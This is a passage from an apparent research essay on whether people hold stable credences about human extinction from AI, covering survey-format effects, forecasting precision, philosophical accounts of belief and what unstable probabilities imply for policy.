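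The widths of the ranges may also come from the interviewer's examples. The examples were under 20%, between 30% and 40%, and over 80%, which span 20, 10 and 20 points. Of the people who gave a number first, 33% then gave a range exactly 20 points wide and 28% gave one exactly 10 points wide. People can construct a range from cues, just as they can a single number, but people who think in tens would often choose these widths anyway, so the match may be a coincidence. Repeating the survey with narrower examples, such as "between 2% and 5%", would show whether the ranges shrink.

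A range also does not show whether a person has, in Levi's terms, no definite credence or one that she can express only roughly. The interviewer told people they could give a range if they were "uncertain about the chances", which covers both cases.

Some vagueness has an identifiable source. People also estimated their chances of entering a nursing home or buying long-term care insurance. The 2022 version of the study, *Precise or imprecise probabilities?*, reports that far fewer people gave rounded or imprecise answers to these questions when they supposed they knew whether they would develop dementia. Researchers surveying people about AI could ask for the probability of extinction, then ask again on the assumption that machines can do every task by 2040. If people's ranges narrowed, much of their vagueness would be about the technology's progress rather than its danger.

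### When 50% means "no idea"

Some people say "50%" about events that are plainly unlikely, a pattern that has appeared in surveys about risks such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, concluded that some respondents were using "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea. The cluster of answers at 50% disappeared when the researchers gave people a scale with explicit options instead of letting them supply any number. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) also attributes the extra 50% answers to people using the phrase, rather than judging the probability to be 50%.

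In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50% than after giving other answers. The probabilities given by people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, as one would expect if they had relied less on what they knew about their health.

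In the dementia study, by contrast, people who first answered 50% were hardly more likely than respondents overall to give a range afterwards (47.6% compared with 46.5%), and their ranges were no wider. One way to reconcile the findings is to distinguish having no idea from having a broad range in mind. Someone who has never considered her chance of dementia may have no range to report, and so construct one when an interviewer invites her to give it. Hardly anyone gave a range of 0 to 100%, which would express complete ignorance.

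The ESPAI's question about extinction had an empty box for the answer, a format in which people tend to write "fifty-fifty". Any cluster of researchers at 50% could therefore come from the use of that phrase or from the pull towards equal shares. Only the pull towards equal shares should also produce a cluster at 20% on the survey's question with five outcomes, because English has no phrase like "fifty-fifty" for five possibilities.

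### Doubting one's own answer

A person can give a single number and still doubt it. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked 1,000 people to estimate the chance that $100 invested in large American companies would be worth less than a certain amount in a year. They then asked how certain each person was that their answer was within one percentage point of the best estimate given what they knew. People expressed at least some doubt about 97% of the forecasts.

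More doubtful people gave answers nearer 50%. Enke and Graeber measured this most precisely in a task with a correct answer, in which 500 people saw coloured balls from one of two bags and judged how likely they were to have come from each bag. When the correct probability rose by 10 points, the answers of people with no doubt rose by about 7 points on average, while those of people who were 50% doubtful rose by about 5. Doubtful people also tended to change their answers more when the same problem came up again, though the correlation was modest, at .30. When Enke and Graeber made the problems harder by writing the numbers as sums, doubt increased and answers moved closer to 50%, so difficulty seems to cause this shift.

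Enke and Graeber give a real example in a column about their research. In April 2011, intelligence officers told President Obama there was a 30% to 95% probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. Obama called it 50:50, "a flip of the coin", although the middle of that range is 62.5%.

For an unlikely event, a pull towards 50% raises the answer. Suppose two researchers find the same arguments about AI equally persuasive, and each would say 1% if she fully trusted her own reasoning. The first does, so she says 1%, while the second gives 50% a weight of one tenth and says 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. Her answer is about six times as high only because she doubts her own judgement. Enke and Graeber's question takes a few seconds to answer, so an AI survey could include it and check whether the people with the most doubt also give the highest probabilities.

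This kind of doubt differs from an indeterminate credence. Ana might know that her credence is 20% and still suspect that a cleverer person with the same evidence would reach a different figure.

### What forecasters lose by rounding

If people's numbers were only arbitrary picks from broad ranges, coarser numbers would do just as well. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The 380 questions concerned world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into equal bins and replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With two bins, for example, every forecast below 50% became 25%. They then compared the squared errors before and after. These are the median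 increases in error across the questions:

| Number of bins | Untrained people working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 142% |
| 3 | 4% | 7% | 55% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their forecasts had little error before rounding. But rounding into seven bins made those forecasts worse in every part of the scale, including the middle.

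Arbitrary picks would have produced the opposite result. Suppose Ana's attitude to an election covers the range from 20% to 40%, and she picks a number from it at random. Replacing each pick with 30% would remove the randomness and slightly reduce her average error. The superforecasters' errors grew instead, so the differences between their numbers must have carried information. Still, by a deliberately cautious test, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability, or steps of roughly nine percentage points.

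About three quarters of the forecasts in the tournament were multiples of five, so round numbers can still be usefully precise. The forecasters may still have constructed those numbers while answering. Friedman and colleagues found that an hour of training in probability increased the precision people could justify, and so did working in a team.

These findings carry over poorly to extinction from AI. The forecasters predicted events an average of 76 days before the question closed, and they could learn from the results. Even under those conditions, the evidence for precision was weakest among small probabilities, where most answers about extinction lie. When Friedman and colleagues replaced all forecasts below about 14% with 7%, the average error across all forecasters rose by 3.4%, but the error on the median question fell slightly. So there is no clear evidence that ordinary forecasters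 can tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance, even a few months ahead. The ESPAI's medians of 5% and 10% are both below 14%. Superforecasters did make useful distinctions in that range, but nobody knows whether their skill extends to events decades away.

More outcomes would help only if there were very many of them. If 150 independent events each had a 2% chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. A forecaster would therefore need to see about 150 non-events in a row before she had good reason to reject 2% in favour of something much lower, and she would need many millions to confirm a figure like 1 in 30 million. Human extinction can't provide a record like this, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

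### Ranges for AI risk

The ESPAI and the XPT asked for single probabilities of extinction. The survey at the Harvard event offered seven ranges, but the researchers chose them, so someone who ticked 40–60% might have had a credence of exactly 45%, or might have thought that anything from 10% to 90% was reasonable. Wide options can also hide changes of mind. A person who moved from 42% to 58% during the evening would have counted among the 54 who chose the same range twice.

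Surveys about AI timelines often report an individual's spread of possible dates, which can be mistaken for a range of probabilities. If Ana gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 80, both probabilities may be exact, just as a gambler who can't predict where a roulette ball will land can know that each of the 37 numbers has a chance of exactly 1 in 37. Ana's credence is indeterminate only if she can't say whether the chance within 5 years is 5%, 10% or 20%.

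An indeterminate credence could easily explain answers of 5% and 10%. A researcher whose credence ranges from 2% to 15% might give either number, depending on the question's wording. Her credence would still be informative, since it rules out 1 in 30 million and 50%.

The public's answers of 2% and 1 in 30 million are harder to interpret. Measured in percentage points, an attitude that covers both need not be unusually vague. The range need only be two points wide, a tenth of the typical width in the dementia study. Half of the people who gave ranges in that study started them at 0%, and a range such as "under 20%" contains both figures. But percentage points are a poor measure of vagueness for rare disasters. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a forum post that discusses Friedman and colleagues' work, argues for measuring precision in bits instead. If one bit is a doubling of the odds, 5%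 and 10% are about one bit apart, while 1 in 30 million and 2% are about 19 bits apart. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths and a 1 in 30 million chance means fewer than 300, so someone whose attitude covers both has told us little more than that she thinks extinction is unlikely.

A survey could test whether people have such attitudes by asking for the lowest and highest probabilities they consider reasonable, first as percentages and later as "1 in X" with the list of rare events. If someone says "between 0.001% and 5%" and later gives similar limits in the other form, her range is a lasting feature of what she thinks. If she says "between 1% and 5%" and later "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million", the two ranges don't overlap, and the form of the question has determined the range as well as the point estimate.

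## What would make it true that someone has a credence

Philosophers disagree about what having a credence involves, so even a complete record of someone's answers would not show whether she had one before the survey. Suppose Fay, a member of the public, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% when asked for a percentage and at 1 in 30 million when asked for "1 in X". These answers match the Forecasting Research Institute's medians. If a credence is a number in her memory, at least one of her answers was a bad attempt to recall it. If it is a readiness to act in certain ways, whether she has one depends more on what she would do about AI than on what she typed.

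### Readiness to act

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the classic version of the second idea in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He proposed that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the suggestion that strong beliefs come with strong feelings, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted.

In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks she knows which road to take, but could cross a field to ask someone. The more she doubts herself, the further she will walk. Suppose that reaching the right place is worth *r* to her, reaching the wrong place is worth *w*, and the longest walk she would make costs her *c*. If she asks, she ends up with *r* − *c*. If she doesn't, she can expect *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*, where *p* is her credence that she has the right road. At the longest walk she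 would make, the two are equal, so

*p* = 1 − *c* / (*r* − *w*).

If taking the wrong road would delay her by an hour and she would spend up to 15 minutes asking for directions, her credence that she has the right road is 1 − 15/60, or 75%.

Ramsey thought that offering people bets was a basically sound but inexact way to measure belief. An extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people enjoy gambling while others hate it. He also warned that proposing a bet might change the person's opinion, just as a physicist who introduces an electric charge to measure a field may disturb the field. His own method used choices among anything a person might want, not only money. He compared the psychology it assumed to Newtonian mechanics, which is useful even though it is false. Later *representation theorems* give conditions under which one can work out a person's credences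 from their preferences.

Fay could never collect on a bet on extinction, but we could ask what she would pay to make extinction less likely. Suppose she usually pays about $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and a proposed policy would halve the risk of extinction from AI. If her credence is 2%, the policy removes a 1% chance of her dying with everyone else, which is worth $100,000 at her usual rate. If her credence is 1 in 30 million, the policy is worth about 17 cents. So if she would consistently refuse to pay more than a few cents, her 2% was a misreport. If the amount she would pay changes with the form of the question, as people's prices for the unpleasant noise changed with the starting amount, there is no single degree to which she is prepared to act on the belief, and on Ramsey's account she has no single credence.

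### Credence as a basic concept

In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek criticised definitions of credence in terms of bets or, more broadly, preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences. He is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest, but he won't bet on it because he doesn't care what he wins or loses. If such a monk is possible, having a credence can't consist in being disposed to choose one thing over another. They conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept, which we understand from its place in our best theory of rational belief and decision rather than from a definition.

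In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?*, Clarke and Staffel (2022) debate how credence relates to ordinary belief. Clarke thinks credence is a technical concept that generalises belief, much as the concept of an ellipse generalises that of a circle. If so, it would not be surprising if people had credences but reported them badly, since most have never learned the concept.

On Eriksson and Hájek's view, Fay could have had a stable credence that neither her answers nor her actions reveal. They can still treat her answers and actions as evidence about it, but that evidence is poor. If her credence was 2% all along, her second answer was too low by a factor of 600,000. The mere possibility that she had a stable credence is little reason to think she did.

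Williamson (2020) points out in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* that "degree of belief" can mean more than one thing. The strength of Fay's belief could mean how worried she feels, how much she would pay for safety, or how hard it would be to change her mind. One of these might be steady while the others are not.

### When dispositions conflict

According to *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000), to believe something is to be disposed to do, feel and think the things that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will look there if she wants one, feel surprised if it is gone, and infer that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is essential, and some exceptions don't count against the belief. For example, a man too stingy to offer his guests a beer can still believe that he has some.

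Some people have only part of the pattern. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend she sincerely denies it, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his excuses. A credence of 0.6 would misdescribe her, because she is never mildly confident, but quite sure in some situations that he smokes and quite sure in others that he doesn't. If her belief changes with the situation, it is hard to say what she believes while she is busy at work and not thinking about her son. Schwitzgebel holds that once we know all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

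The same difficulty arises for Fay. If we say that her credence was 2% during the first survey and 1 in 30 million during the second, we still have to say what it was when she was cooking dinner the week before. Perhaps she is disposed to support strict laws on AI when she thinks in percentages, and to laugh at them when she thinks about lightning. In that case she resembles Geraldine, and no number describes her. But if only the numbers change, while her worries, her votes and the articles she chooses to read stay the same, then she has a stable attitude, and the conflict is confined to the numbers she gives.

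A person with a credence does more than state a probability. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* takes up the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's point that a belief involves many kinds of tendencies. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, skate warily and imagine falling in. A person who types "2%" on a survey and never thinks about AI again has few of the tendencies we would expect in someone who thought humanity had a one in fifty chance of dying out.

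*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) disputes Schwitzgebel's account. Schwitzgebel calls his own account superficial, meaning that it identifies a belief with a surface pattern and not with whatever causes the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers of mind instead think that, in central cases, a person who believes something has a mental representation of it, which she can store and recall. If credences are like that, Fay had one only if something in her mind represented how likely extinction was. In the sampling models, she might have only a tendency to imagine no catastrophes, which could lead to either of her answers but represents neither number.

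### The best interpretation of a life

Interpretivists hold that what a person believes depends on the whole pattern of her behaviour. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, someone has a belief if attributing it to her, along with other beliefs and desires, captures the pattern in what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Heddy, who boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions. Her behaviour is much easier to understand if she believes that a hurricane may be coming. Dennett compares beliefs to the equator, which isn't a visible line on the ground, though it can still be true that a country lies on it.

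For an interpretivist, Fay's credence is whichever number best makes sense of everything she does, given what she wants. Her survey answers are a small part of what she does, and one of them might be a slip that the rest of her life contradicts. But very little in an ordinary life would distinguish a credence of 2% from one of 1 in 30 million. A 2% chance of human extinction reduces the expected value of her pension by about 2% at most, so paying into it makes sense with either credence. She can do almost nothing about AI on her own, so doing nothing also fits both. A credence of 90% would be harder to reconcile with decades of careful saving.

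Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson accept that two incompatible interpretations of a person can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. An interpretivist would probably say this about Fay. Her attitude excludes high probabilities but leaves open an enormous range of low ones. This is a form of indeterminate credence whose limits come from how she lives, so she might not be able to state them if asked for a range in a survey.

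### Doubts about precise credences

Some philosophers doubt that people have precise credences about much of anything. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people could not keep track of all the probabilities they would need. To be ready to revise a credence by the rules of probability, a person needs a probability for the claim together with each combination of evidence she might come across. Ten possible pieces of evidence, each of which may turn out true or false, give just over a thousand combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Harman thought that people mostly believe things outright, and that how strongly they believe them is a by-product of how they revise their beliefs.

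Richard Holton goes further, arguing that people can't form credences at all. He points out that in ordinary English, people say they believe there is a 30% chance of rain, but nobody says they believe to the 30% level that it will rain. The number is part of what they believe. This is an outright belief about a chance, which a person can hold just as she believes that Paris is in France. Holton also cites experiments in which some people read that an animal in a story was probably a dog, and others read that it definitely was. Both groups judged it about equally likely to chew slippers, even though the first group remembered that it might not be a dog. If people reasoned with credences, the first group's doubt should have lowered their answers.

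Terry Horgan calls it a myth that people have an exact numerical attitude to practically every claim they can understand. He thinks evidence supports a claim to a definite numerical degree only in special circumstances. These would include drawing a ball from an urn of known contents, but not extinction from AI.

The forecasts that Friedman and colleagues studied count against the strongest of these doubts. Rounding the superforecasters' numbers made the forecasts less accurate, so the superforecasters must have had opinions finer than "likely" or "unlikely". Holton can reply that they had outright beliefs about chances, such as that some event had a 62% chance of happening. The number would then be part of what they believed, rather than a measure of how strongly they believed it. But Fay's answers don't suggest that she had a belief like this. If she had believed outright that the chance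 of extinction was 2%, she should have given an equivalent answer in the second survey. She may believe outright only that the chance is small, which she can express with either number.

Nick Chater, one of the psychologists who developed the Bayesian sampler, extends the doubt to all beliefs. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and motives for a questioner to uncover. In his view, they improvise their thoughts from moment to moment, and they stay fairly consistent because they draw on memories of earlier thoughts, much as judges follow precedents. Schwitzgebel also denies that beliefs are items in a store, but he thinks a person can believe something for years by keeping the right dispositions.

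If Chater is right, Fay improvised both her answers, but she would also be improvising if she said that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. She would give that answer every time, in any form. So people can improvise an answer and still be very consistent if their knowledge leaves them little choice. Chater's claim therefore can't explain by itself why answers about AI are much less stable than answers about coins. The difference must come from how much people's knowledge and memories limit what they can improvise.

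### Having a belief and being ready to form one

Robert Audi's 1994 distinction between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe makes the disagreement easier to state. A *dispositional belief* is one that a person already has but isn't thinking about, such as her belief about which street she lives on. A *disposition to believe* is only a readiness to form a belief. Someone reading by a window may be disposed to believe that the rain has stopped, because she would see it as soon as she looked up, but she doesn't believe it yet.

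Other cases are less clear. You have probably never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but you could answer immediately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that people implicitly believe whatever they could swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs. On this view, someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than eleven. Because swiftness is a matter of degree, the proposal gives no sharp boundary between having a belief and being ready to form one.

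If Fay had a stored credence, it was a dispositional credence, which the surveys asked her to report. On the constructive view, she had only a disposition to form a credence, and the credence she formed depended on the form of the question. Because her answer varied in this way, we can't settle the matter by counting whatever she was ready to say as something she already thought. If she could have quickly derived the same number from every form of the question, there would be little point in arguing over whether she already had it.

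A credence that Fay forms when someone asks is still real. If she remembers her answer of 2% and relies on it a month later to decide whether to sign a petition, she has a dispositional credence by then, even though she had none before the survey. If she has forgotten the figure by the evening, her credence lasted only a few minutes.

### Testing the argument premise by premise

With these accounts in view, we can set out the argument from Fay's unstable answers to her lack of a stable credence:

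1. Fay answered 2% in one form and 1 in 30 million in the other, and she didn't change her mind in between.
2. The difference is too large to be an error in reporting.
3. Nothing else that she did, felt or was disposed to do singled out one number.
4. A person has a stable numerical credence only if something she says, does, feels or is disposed to do singles out one number.
5. Therefore, Fay had no stable numerical credence before the surveys.

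Holders of the different accounts would respond in different ways:

| Account | Response to the argument |
|---|---|
| Stored credence with response error | Reject premise 2, because the form of the question or the examples distorted her report |
| Ramsey | Reject premise 3 if she is steadily prepared to act to one degree, or premise 1 if the questions changed her opinion |
| Eriksson and Hájek | Reject premise 4, because they don't define credence by behaviour or preferences |
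| Schwitzgebel | Reject premise 3 only if most of her dispositions fit one number |
| Interpretivists | Reject premise 3 only if one number makes the best sense of her life as a whole |
| Harman, Holton and Horgan | Accept the conclusion, though their own reasons for it don't depend on unstable answers |
| Chater | Accept the conclusion, and deny that she had any stored belief to report |

Premise 1 is open to doubt because the list of rare events might have changed Fay's mind, in which case 2% could have been her settled credence until she read the list. Premise 2 is plausible for answers as far apart as Fay's, but it would be much less plausible for a researcher who said 5% one day and 10% the next.

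Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, which a survey can't establish just by asking for numbers. Researchers would need to find out what Fay would pay, how she would vote and how she would feel on hearing various pieces of news, and then check whether these fitted one number better than others. The pension example suggests that they would not, at least among low probabilities, but they might for someone who has spent years working on AI risk. Such a person may have chosen her career, turned down other jobs and argued for particular laws because she thought the danger was closer to 20% than to 1%.

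Eriksson and Hájek reject premise 4, so they can avoid the conclusion whatever researchers discover. But then Fay could have a credence that none of her answers or actions distinguishes from other possible credences, and it is hard to see how anyone could use it.

### Comparisons without numbers

The conclusion is only that Fay had no stable *number*. She might still have thought for years that AI is more likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. In *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) note that comparative judgements appear more reliable and more stable over time than single numbers. They also quote the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who in 1940 called comparisons such as "more likely than" the "primordial intuition of probability". Koopman thought people could construct numbers from these comparisons only under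 very special conditions.

Such a construction needs events with known chances. Fay could compare extinction from AI with a fair coin landing heads several times in a row. Five heads have a 3.1% chance and six have a 1.6% chance, so if she thinks extinction is less likely than five heads but more likely than six, her credence is about 2%. For her credence to be 1 in 30 million, she would have to place extinction between 24 and 25 heads. If she can say only that extinction is less likely than five heads, her comparison doesn't give even an approximate number.

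Comparisons can sometimes fix a number even without a coin. In an example from Ibeling and colleagues, a person thinks that two events, A and B, are exactly as likely as not to happen together. She also thinks that A is exactly as likely given B as B is on its own. If *b* is her credence in B, her credence that both happen is *b* × *b*. This must equal one half, so *b* is 1/√2, or about 71%. Hardly anyone makes such exact comparisons about AI, so most people's comparisons will be consistent with a range of numbers.

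Comparisons can also rule out numbers. Suppose Fay accepts an astronomer's estimate that an asteroid has a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. If she still thinks AI is the greater danger, her credence can't be as low as her second answer, 1 in 30 million, so she has to give up either the comparison or that answer. If she gives up the answer without hesitation, the comparison was the more settled of the two.

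Some comparisons may be no more stable than the numbers. The public's median for extinction from AI was far above a person's chance of dying from lightning in one form of the question and far below it in the other. Comparisons between similar dangers should be steadier, as the order of Slovic and Monahan's patients was, because a form of question that lowers one number will probably lower the other too. But preference reversals are a reason not to infer Fay's ranking from her numbers. A researcher would need to ask her directly whether AI or an asteroid is more likely to cause extinction, once before she sees the list of rare events and again some weeks after. If she names AI both times, she has a lasting opinion about which danger is greater, even if her percentages have changed completely.

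## Whether constructed credences count as unavailable probabilities

A government deciding what to do about AI can't wait for Fay to have a settled credence, but some decision rules don't need one. The best known is *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue about which principles people would choose for their society. He did not recommend it for decisions in general, and one of his conditions for using it was that people have no basis, or only a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.

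In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people discovered that AI researchers were giving odds of 10%, 20% or more for an AI catastrophe. Suppose a lawmaker asks whether to rely on such numbers. Someone impressed by the survey evidence might argue as follows:

1. The probability a person gives for an AI catastrophe depends on an arbitrary feature of the question, such as whether it asks for a percentage or for "1 in X".
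2. No form of the question has a better claim than the others to give the right number.
3. A number that would have been very different under an equally good form is not fit to guide a choice.
4. Therefore probabilities of AI catastrophe are unavailable, and decision-makers may use a rule that does without them.

The value of reducing AI risk depends heavily on which probability one uses. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction from AI. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it would save 8 billion × 1%, or 80 million expected lives, if the risk is 2%. If the risk is 1 in 30 million, it would save 8 billion ÷ 60 million, or about 133. Governments would accept enormous costs to save 80 million people, though they routinely pass up chances to save 133.

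Maximin does not favour this measure, because extinction is the worst outcome with or without it and the rule ignores how likely that outcome is. Maximin would favour only an option that removed the possibility of extinction altogether, such as never building the dangerous systems, and it would do so whether the probability was 1 in 30 million or 2%. Rawls's other conditions restrict the rule to cases where the safe option guarantees something people can live with, so that they care little about gaining more, and where the alternatives carry outcomes they could hardly accept. If giving up advanced AI meant giving up cures for common diseases, many people would care a good deal about losing them.

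People can also favour worst-case reasoning without calling any probability unavailable. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who decide pessimistically because they lack sharp probabilities from people who give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. Unstable survey answers matter only for the first group's reasoning.

### Three meanings of "unavailable"

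A probability could be unavailable because it is *unheld*, meaning nobody has it in mind before being asked. It could be *unstable*, meaning nobody can produce a number that stays roughly the same under other reasonable methods. Or it could be *unsupported*, meaning the evidence doesn't justify it over very different numbers.

Survey answers bear most directly on whether people hold a probability, though how much they prove depends on what a credence is. They also bear on whether people can produce a stable probability, but only for the people and methods that researchers have tested. Fay's answers to two survey questions are weak evidence of what a trained team could do in six months.

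Unstable answers show even less about what the evidence supports. If a survey asked the public how likely an asteroid is to wipe out humanity, the answers might well be as unstable as those about AI. But as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones occur. Physics then helps them estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. The probability is therefore available to anyone who consults the astronomers, whatever the public says. Answers can also be stable without any evidence to support them, as they would be if everyone answered "50%" to every version of the question because they had no idea.

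Rawls's condition is about whether people have a *basis* for their estimates, and so are most claims that the probability of an AI catastrophe is unavailable. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, says that the likelihood of unprecedented events such as runaway AI is often difficult or impossible to quantify. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* quotes Keynes on matters with "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The argument from unstable answers therefore moves from the premise that people can't produce consistent numbers to the separate conclusion that nobody could justify a number.

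A defender could try to close this gap by saying that answers are unstable *because* the evidence is thin. That is plausible, since the form of a question tends to matter less to people who know more. But someone's answers can also be unstable because she doesn't know evidence that exists, as when the public is asked about asteroids. The best test would be to vary the form of the question for the people who know the evidence best. If their answers also moved by a factor of thousands, we would have serious reason to doubt that the evidence favours any particular number. The lasting disagreement between experts and superforecasters in the XPT is a weaker reason for the same doubt.

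Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the numbers are unsupported does not rely on the psychology of surveys. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI to allow such an estimate. There is also no tested theory of AI progress and governance that could be used to estimate the risk, as physics is used for asteroids. They conclude that forecasters can only guess.

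The policy implications are less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of such guesses. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from a similar lack of probabilities and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", a rule for dangers to which people can't assign probabilities, and finds that the principle would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of the threat. The lack of a probability therefore settles very little about policy unless we also decide who should bear the burden of proof.

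### Building a number with care

A probability can be available even if people have to construct it, just as a bridge's safe load is available to an engineer who has to calculate it. If people can construct probabilities, they can follow guidelines for doing so well, like those researchers have proposed for constructing values. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests that forecasters practise estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, check their answers for contradictions, and break a rare disaster into a tree of more likely steps.

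Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, and Ana thinks each has at least a 20% chance if the earlier ones have happened. She is committed to a probability of at least 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. To reach 1 in 30 million, she would have to give the five steps an average chance of about 3%. Judging whether a step is nearer 20% or 3% is hard, but it is much more like everyday judgements than choosing between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30 million is.

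However, whoever draws the tree partly decides the answer, just as whoever words a question does. If Ana is unsure about every step and says 50% each time, a tree with five steps gives 3% and a tree with ten gives 0.1%. Checking for contradictions would catch a forecaster who thought war less likely in the next three years than in the next one, but it wouldn't determine the credence, because a person can be consistent with a credence of 2% or with one of 1 in 30 million. A better safeguard would be to have several people draw different trees for the same disaster. A government would still learn something from results that differed by a factor of ten, but a difference by a factor of 600,000 would mean that careful construction had failed.

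Since nobody can score a forecast of extinction, Karger and colleagues propose a substitute called *reciprocal scoring*. They would randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer. The teams would get feedback in days instead of decades. In some other settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, this has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object that when evidence is scarce, the easiest way to predict another team may be to start from the published medians from earlier tournaments.

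If both teams answer in percentages, and percentages push everyone's answers up, each team will earn a good score by predicting an inflated number. Researchers could instead have one team answer in percentages and the other as "1 in X". Agreement between the teams would then be much better evidence that the answer format didn't produce the number.

### Learning from forecasts that can be scored

The premise that no form of question is privileged would be false if one form reliably gave more accurate answers. It also matters who is answering, since trained forecasters may be less easily moved than the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the two groups' accuracy on the first 38 XPT questions with known outcomes. The educated public's average score would have put it around the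 third percentile of the tournament's participants. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that such a record is a reason to use probabilities, because they show who is consistently right about AI progress.

But participants' accuracy on the same 38 questions gave almost no guidance about whom to believe on extinction, because its correlations with their forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero. Superforecasters may well give steadier answers than the public when the form changes, but their good general record did not protect them from large mistakes about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given a probability of only 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%.

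Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record could never expose someone who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who gives the true probability of every event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Even under logarithmic scoring, which heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that happens, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

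This overstates the difficulty, because only one question in a hundred separates the two forecasters and luck on the rest hides the difference. About 1,400 questions would be enough to tell them apart if both answered the same ones and every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Hospitals and insurers could supply that many rare events, so researchers could find out whether people answer better in percentages or as "1 in X" in this range, and whether practice helps.

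Test questions could not check much smaller probabilities, because it would take about 14 million of them to expose a forecaster who never goes below one in a million. And someone who can judge rare surgical complications would have learned from thousands of earlier operations, while AI risk has no comparable record. Success on such questions would show that a method can handle small probabilities, but not that there is enough evidence about AI for it to use.

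### Whether a rule can do without probabilities

A decision-maker who gives up on probabilities still has to choose which disasters to guard against. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers make this point in *False Dichotomy Alert* against Nassim Taleb, a statistician known for his work on extreme events who has criticised forecasting tournaments. If no one can say that one disaster is less probable than another, they argue, anyone with a frightening enough story can veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues reply that dismissing a claim as frivolous is already a tacit judgement of probability, and that it is better to make that judgement openly and try to improve it.

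Narayanan and Kapoor are open to the same charge. They say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, and one of their readers asks how they can know this if the risk can't be estimated.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answer that the probability of crossing some line is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. If *P*(*x*) is the chance that a disaster kills more than *x* people, the expected deaths from disasters that kill more than *K* people are

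*K* × *P*(*K*) + the area under *P*(*x*) beyond *K*.

The second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose two dangers each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, so the first term is 10,000 deaths for both. If *P*(*x*) falls beyond that point in proportion to 1/*x*² for one danger and 1/*x*^1.1 for the other, the totals are 20,000 and 110,000 deaths, and a forecaster could get the 1% right for both and still miss most of that difference.

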